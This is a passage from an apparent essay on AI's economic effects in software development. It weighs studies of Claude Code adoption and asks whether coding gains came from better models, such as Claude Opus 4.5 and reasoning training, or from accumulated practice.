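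Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by 12% in older ones. The smaller gain could be due to chance. Old software may limit the gains from AI, as David's old factories limited the gains from electricity, but the newer projects also used more modern programming languages, which might explain some of the difference.

Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. An AI company's revenue can therefore grow much faster than its customers' output.

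### Which delays depend on better algorithms

Economic effects in software came late partly because the models weren't good enough. Autocomplete arrived in 2022, but agents that edit several files, run the code and correct their mistakes spread only in 2025, soon after the first reasoning models. RLVR, the method used to train reasoning models, works well on code, so it is a plausible cause of the improvement.

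Some evidence suggests that better models also increased the gains after adoption. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. The effect of adoption on their commits fell and then levelled off, but rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. There was no such rise among early users of autocomplete, whose model hardly changed. They conclude that better models mattered more than practice. Another study, by He and colleagues, found that gains grew with accumulated use, but could not separate practice from better models. When He and colleagues tested an invented release date in August 2025, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

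The timing in the first study favours better models as the explanation, although the rise covers only the last weeks of the period. The timing can't separate the effect of one idea from that of the whole model, because Opus 4.5 may have differed from its predecessor in its data, size and several stages of training. Neither study isolates reasoning training, so we can't yet say how much of the gain in coding came from it.

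Other delays have little to do with any algorithm. A better training method won't by itself lead small firms to try AI, managers to redesign their work or users to find a new app. The need for checking depends partly on the algorithm. People review AI-written code because it is sometimes wrong, so a more reliable model should need less review. But somebody first has to establish that the model is reliable. At the company in He and colleagues' study, people had already begun to review less without knowing whether the code would be hard to maintain.
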